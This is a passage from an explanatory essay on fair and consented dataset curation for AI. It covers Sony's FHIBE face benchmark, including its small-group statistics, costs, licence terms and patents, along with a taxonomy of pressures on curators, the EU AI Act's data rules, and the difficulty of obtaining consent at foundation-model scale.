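Suppose a model fails on one of nine images. Its observed error rate is 11%, but the true rate could be very different. If the images are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 48%. The lower limit is the error rate *p* at which one or more failures in nine would occur only 2.5% of the time:

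1 − (1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.003

The upper limit is the rate at which one failure or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁹ + 9*p*(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.48

The model might therefore work very well for this group or fail almost half the time. Even nine successes out of nine would be compatible with an error rate as high as 34%.

The images are not fully independent either. Each person could submit up to ten, so all nine might show one or two people. If a model has trouble with one man's beard, it may fail on every picture of him, and the developer will learn about him instead of a group. Even some broad categories contain few people. The face-verification results for people of Oceanian ancestry are based on 11 individuals, and FaceNet scored 58% for them, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

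When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they considered only those with at least ten people and required stronger evidence as the number of comparisons rose. These precautions reduce false alarms, but they make real differences between small groups easier to miss. The ten-person rule also excludes at least half of the 1,234 groups.

Sony AI says its team defined the 1,234 groups, but Hutiri and Hoag give a design target of 50 groups based on age, pronouns and ancestry. An even spread would have given each of the 50 groups about 206 images, from around 40 people. With an error rate of 11%, 200 independent images would narrow the interval to roughly 7% to 16%, which is precise enough to be useful. Recruitment did not produce an even spread, so a developer needs to check how many people are in a group before relying on its score.

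### Cost, access and Sony's interests

The team spent nearly $308,500 collecting the 28,703 original images, an average of $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total of $758,500 comes to about $74 for each of the 10,318 released images. Rejections are part of the reason, raising the collection cost per usable image to about $30.

The true cost was higher because the figures leave out the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who contributed at least part-time at various points over two to three years. A later project might save money by reusing the procedures, but it would still have to pay participants and check their pictures. The makers of GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 pictures of objects, reported a cost of $1.08 per image, also without researchers' time, but they did not need to handle people's personal information.

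Anyone who registers and accepts the terms can download FHIBE for free, except in countries under a US embargo. Users may use it only to evaluate or reduce bias. They may not train other models on it, try to identify the participants or use it to predict traits such as race. They also may not use it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. This keeps participants from contributing to systems they might object to, but it also prevents anyone from using FHIBE to check police facial recognition for bias, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest.

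Sony AI funded the whole project. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, Sony Group also had patent applications pending in the United States, Europe and China when the paper appeared, with Andrews and Xiang as the inventors. The applications cover aspects of the dataset's specification and annotation techniques. Outside researchers can check the bias findings because the data and code are public. The comparison with other datasets is more open to question, since the team chose the criteria and had designed FHIBE to do well on them.

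The patent applications could matter more to other curators. Xiang told AIhub that she hoped others would copy the project and scale it up, but a granted patent might give Sony some control over who could. She also reported in December 2025 that several Sony teams were using FHIBE to check their models and that many institutions had downloaded it. Those are early signs of interest, though a download does not show that a developer has found or corrected a bias.

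## What institutions and lawmakers would have to change

Many of the problems curators face in building a dataset start outside the project. A curator may lack the money to hire medical experts, or the law may prevent them from releasing hospital records. The taxonomy by Zhao and colleagues therefore also covers the curator's surroundings. It borrows a social ecological model, which places the individual contributor inside widening circles that extend to society and politics. Pressure in one circle can cause trouble in another. For example, if a discipline gives little credit for datasets, a researcher will find it harder to persuade an employer to pay for one.

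### Pressures at five levels

At the individual level, everyone who contributes to a dataset brings assumptions they may not notice, which one participant described as "stuff we swim in that we don't really realize is even there". Zhao and colleagues don't expect curators to get rid of their biases, but they suggest pre-registration, a practice from the social sciences in which researchers publicly state their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before an experiment. Curators would similarly explain and justify their choices before collecting data, which would make it harder to pass off a convenient set of categories as the intended one. But curators can't register an assumption they haven't noticed, so the benefit depends partly on whether someone else reads the plan in time to object.

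Machine learning rewards new models more than new data. One participant called data "kind of a second-class citizen." A researcher who spends two years collecting data carefully may get less credit than a colleague who trains a model on scraped data, and has little reason to maintain the dataset after the paper is published. Zhao and colleagues recommend more conference and journal tracks for datasets, including sub-areas for fairness. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has had a dataset track since 2021. Such tracks give curators somewhere to publish, but hiring committees would also have to value those publications.

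Zhao and colleagues also want universities to teach ethics within computer science courses, and ethics reviewers to require training before they approve a project. Otherwise the work falls to the few people who already care about it. One participant had never heard teammates say that a dataset had to be fair. Another could not remember seeing any guidelines for collecting fair data. Such guidelines exist, but often appear at conferences on human-computer interaction or fairness, which many machine-learning researchers do not follow, so the paper calls for more communication between these communities.

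Organisations control the money for maintaining a dataset after its release, and one participant said that no university or company wants to spend millions on this every year. Zhao and colleagues ask funders to pay for upkeep and to treat a maintenance plan as a research contribution. This is one of their more practical recommendations, because a funder could add a maintenance budget to its grants without waiting for the rest of the field. But grants end, and if data subjects can withdraw their pictures, someone has to answer their requests for as long as people use the dataset.

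Participants also worried about breaking laws they did not fully understand. One consulted an intellectual property lawyer to find out what the team could store, which many curators could not afford to do. Laws differ between countries, so a team that collects pictures in several may need to check the law in each. Zhao and colleagues recommend accessible legal guides and want conferences to include legal risk in their ethics reviews. A standard review would help graduate students who have no lawyer, but conferences usually review a dataset after the curator has collected it. Rejecting the paper then may discourage others, but it does not help people whose pictures the curator has already copied. Guides that curators can read beforehand would probably prevent more harm.

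Data workers need legal protection because researchers have an incentive to pay them less. A researcher with a fixed budget can buy more labels by paying less for each. One participant complained that platforms leave fair pay to individual researchers, "a crazy system that sets absolutely the wrong incentives". Zhao and colleagues want a minimum wage and other legal protections for data workers, but they do not specify those other protections. Lawmakers would have to decide, for instance, whose rules apply when the worker, the platform and the client are in three countries.

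The broadest level is society and politics, where ideas of fairness change. A participant pointed out that societies once accepted racism and made it a crime to be gay. Zhao and colleagues advise curators to retire old datasets or revise them, as ImageNet's maintainers did when they obscured people's faces. Neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded.

Power over datasets is also unequal. According to one participant, a "very, very small elite cadre" of academic institutions with ties to industry creates the datasets that machine-learning researchers use. Another said that when data comes from poorer countries, a single institution elsewhere may get the credit, which gives people in those countries less reason to contribute. The recommended remedies are special conference tracks for datasets from outside the West, travel scholarships, and support for researchers in the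 Global South to create their own datasets. Support for creating datasets matters most, because a travel scholarship only helps someone present a dataset that already exists. Researchers in those regions should also have a say in what support they need, because very few were among the 30 participants.

### Why the authors start at the top

Zhao and colleagues list their detailed recommendations from society down to the individual to emphasise that changes at the top can affect every curator below, whereas relying on personal duty places the burden on people already willing to carry it.

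Competition between laboratories is a good argument for changing institutional rules. Suppose two laboratories want to publish a dataset of faces. One asks for consent, pays its subjects and takes two years. The other scrapes the web and finishes in a month. If reviewers and funders treat the results alike, the first laboratory has lost time and money by behaving better. More ethics training would not help, but a conference rule requiring consent would, because it would apply to both laboratories.

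The interviews support part of this argument. One participant said that getting diverse data ethically is "really hard and really expensive", and suggested that scraping may be the most efficient way to build a fair dataset. The interviews provide much less evidence about what would happen under stricter rules. If a conference required consent, the field's datasets might improve, or the makers of scraped datasets might publish elsewhere.

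The recommendations also do not specify who should do many of the jobs. Some are addressed to conferences, universities and funders, but nobody is assigned to write the legal guides. Several return the work to the curator, who should pre-register, consult communities, obtain consent and keep the dataset up to date. Even institutional changes depend on individuals, because conference committees consist of researchers from the same field that undervalues data work. In their 2025 workshop proposal, *Responsibly Training Foundation Models*, Scheuerman and his co-organisers still listed how to assign responsibility as an open question.

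### Ethics washing, including at Sony

Some participants thought companies talk about fairness mainly for marketing. One called this language "external lip service" that gives way to economic aims. Zhao and colleagues want watchdog organisations to monitor companies' promises about ethical AI, as others already monitor misleading environmental claims, or greenwashing. Researchers and journalists do some of this monitoring now, but usually as individuals.

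The same charge can fairly be made against corporate research, including Sony's. Sony paid for both the interview study and FHIBE, and both are good for its reputation. At least one promotional description overstates how new FHIBE is. In June 2026, Sony staff presented the dataset in Dublin at a conference run by IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. The session description, IAPP's *How to Detect and Reduce Bias in Human-Centric AI Models* (2026), calls FHIBE "the first AI evaluation dataset made with ethics in mind", but FHIBE's makers had already compared it with earlier datasets whose subjects gave consent. All four people listed for the session work for Sony, so the audience may not have heard an outside view.

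The best reply to the charge of ethics washing, or promoting fairness without investing in it, is that Sony did invest. It spent more than $750,000 on FHIBE and lets competitors use the dataset for free. Its researchers also published details that a marketing department would probably have left out, such as the removal of thousands of images on suspicion of fraud. The taxonomy, which has three Sony authors, quotes participants' complaints about big companies.

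This is good evidence that the research is serious, but weaker evidence about Sony as a whole, because the participants complained that fairness often has little effect on products. FHIBE's published results concern publicly available models. Sony says that several of its teams use the dataset, but has said little about what they changed as a result. A watchdog could ask for a product's error rates before and after testing, or for an example of Sony delaying a release because a model did badly.

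Such evidence would not address one participant's concern that a few companies own the most important tools and are also free to define what is fair. Even a sincere company can have too much influence over that definition. FHIBE's high cost makes this more likely, since few universities could pay for an alternative.

### AI governance and the law

AI governance covers the rules and procedures that companies and governments use to control AI. Datasets matter to it because a compliance officer who has to show that a product was tested for bias needs to know who was in the test data and how the curator obtained it.

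Scheuerman discussed the subject with governance professionals at an IAPP conference in Boston on 18 September 2025. According to IAPP's *Responsible Data Curation in AI Governance* (2025), the other panellists were Jevan Hutson of the University of Washington School of Law, Eliza McCullough of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Pedro Reynolds-Cuéllar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The session was meant to give attendees practical strategies.

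*Responsible Data Curation in AI Governance*, the panel's slides by Reynolds-Cuéllar, Hutson and colleagues, defines responsible curation as intentional, ethical and transparent management of data throughout its lifecycle. Most of the remaining slides consist of questions about what a "human rights audit" of a dataset might look like, what companies owe annotators, and how legal, compliance and engineering teams can work together. The final question is what attendees could do the following week to improve curation in their own organisations. The slides don't answer these questions, so they are evidence of the panel's agenda but not of Scheuerman's views. They list the taxonomy as a resource, alongside two Partnership on AI publications about data workers.

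The EU's AI Act already turns some of the advice into law, although Zhao and colleagues do not make this comparison. Article 10 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, to use suitably representative data and check it for bias. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, these rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must publish a summary of their training content. That requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists a ban, in effect since February 2025, on untargeted scraping to build facial recognition databases. These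 rules mainly concern what a dataset contains and what a company discloses. They do not set pay for data workers, and a company can publish a training summary without asking the people in its pictures for permission.

A 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the exception by describing bias correction as a substantial public interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the strict conditions. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate, and the company must not give anyone else access to the sensitive data and must delete it after correcting the bias. These conditions suit a company checking its own product, but a public benchmark like FHIBE exists to be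 shared and kept, so its makers would need a different legal basis, such as the participants' consent.

### Consent at the scale of foundation models

Most of the advice so far suits datasets small enough for a team to inspect, but foundation models need far more data. Scheuerman and his co-organisers note in *Responsibly Training Foundation Models* that ImageNet, with about 14 million images, is now considered too small to train them, while LAION-5B has over five billion. They proposed a one-day workshop for 15 to 35 people at CSCW 2025, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work in Bergen, Norway.

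Under the proposal, participants would decide what five common ethical principles mean for very large datasets: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. They would then identify obstacles to following those principles and suggest ways around them. Separate groups would draft frameworks for composition, process and release. The organisers planned to develop the results into an article or white paper after further workshops.

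A related two-day workshop took place in Los Angeles on 15 and 16 September 2025. Its web page, *Actualizing Ethical Principles for Curating Large-Scale Datasets* (2025), describes it as the first of three, with the Bergen workshop as the second. Zhao, Pine, Walker and Xiang organised it, and Scheuerman is not listed as an organiser. The workshop was also meant to produce a framework, but none from either workshop appears to be public as of December 2026. Their main contribution so far is a clear set of questions.

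Consent shows how hard those questions are. Suppose that seeking permission takes one minute per image. For five billion images:

5,000,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 83 million hours

83 million hours ÷ 2,000 hours per working year ≈ 42,000 working years

A thousand people would need about 42 years to do this work. Many of the images don't show people, but even if only one in ten did, it would take about 4,200 working years. Paying for new images would not be easier, because five billion would cost about $54 billion at FHIBE's average collection cost of $10.75 per image.

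Software could send consent requests much faster, but curators would still need to know where to send them, and a scraped photograph rarely comes with the name and address of everyone in it. Curators could try to identify people with facial recognition, but that would mean processing their faces before they had given permission.

One possible response is to build smaller datasets for specific applications. This could work well for a tool that identifies crop diseases, but it is less helpful to the developer of a foundation model, who wants broad data because the model's future uses are unknown.

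Fairness can also be an argument for large datasets. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which presents a very large multilingual collection of web text, acknowledges that much of the material in web archives is under copyright or has licence terms not intended for such use. But it argues that better language technology can help languages under pressure in the digital age. Asking every writer for permission could leave those languages with too little text to train on. HPLT's makers instead filter out some sensitive content and mark personal information, so that developers can mask it or leave out the document. This is feasible for billions of documents and protects people's privacy, but it doesn't let them choose whether their text is used.

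Data trusts, which Zhao and colleagues recommend as a source of large-scale data, would give people more of a choice. In a typical data trust, people place their data under the control of trustees, who decide on requests to use it. The trustees could answer a developer once on behalf of all the contributors. If each person offered 1,000 photographs, five billion images would require five million people, which is a lot to recruit, though many online services have more users. The trust would still need permission from other people in the photographs, and its members might not represent the public.

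Another option is to require consent only for evaluation data, which FHIBE shows is feasible. Developers could do this now, and it would give them better evidence of bias in models trained on scraped pictures. But the people in those training pictures would be no better off. Someone who appeared in both the benchmark and a scraped training set could withdraw from the benchmark but would still have no practical way to find out which models were trained on their face.
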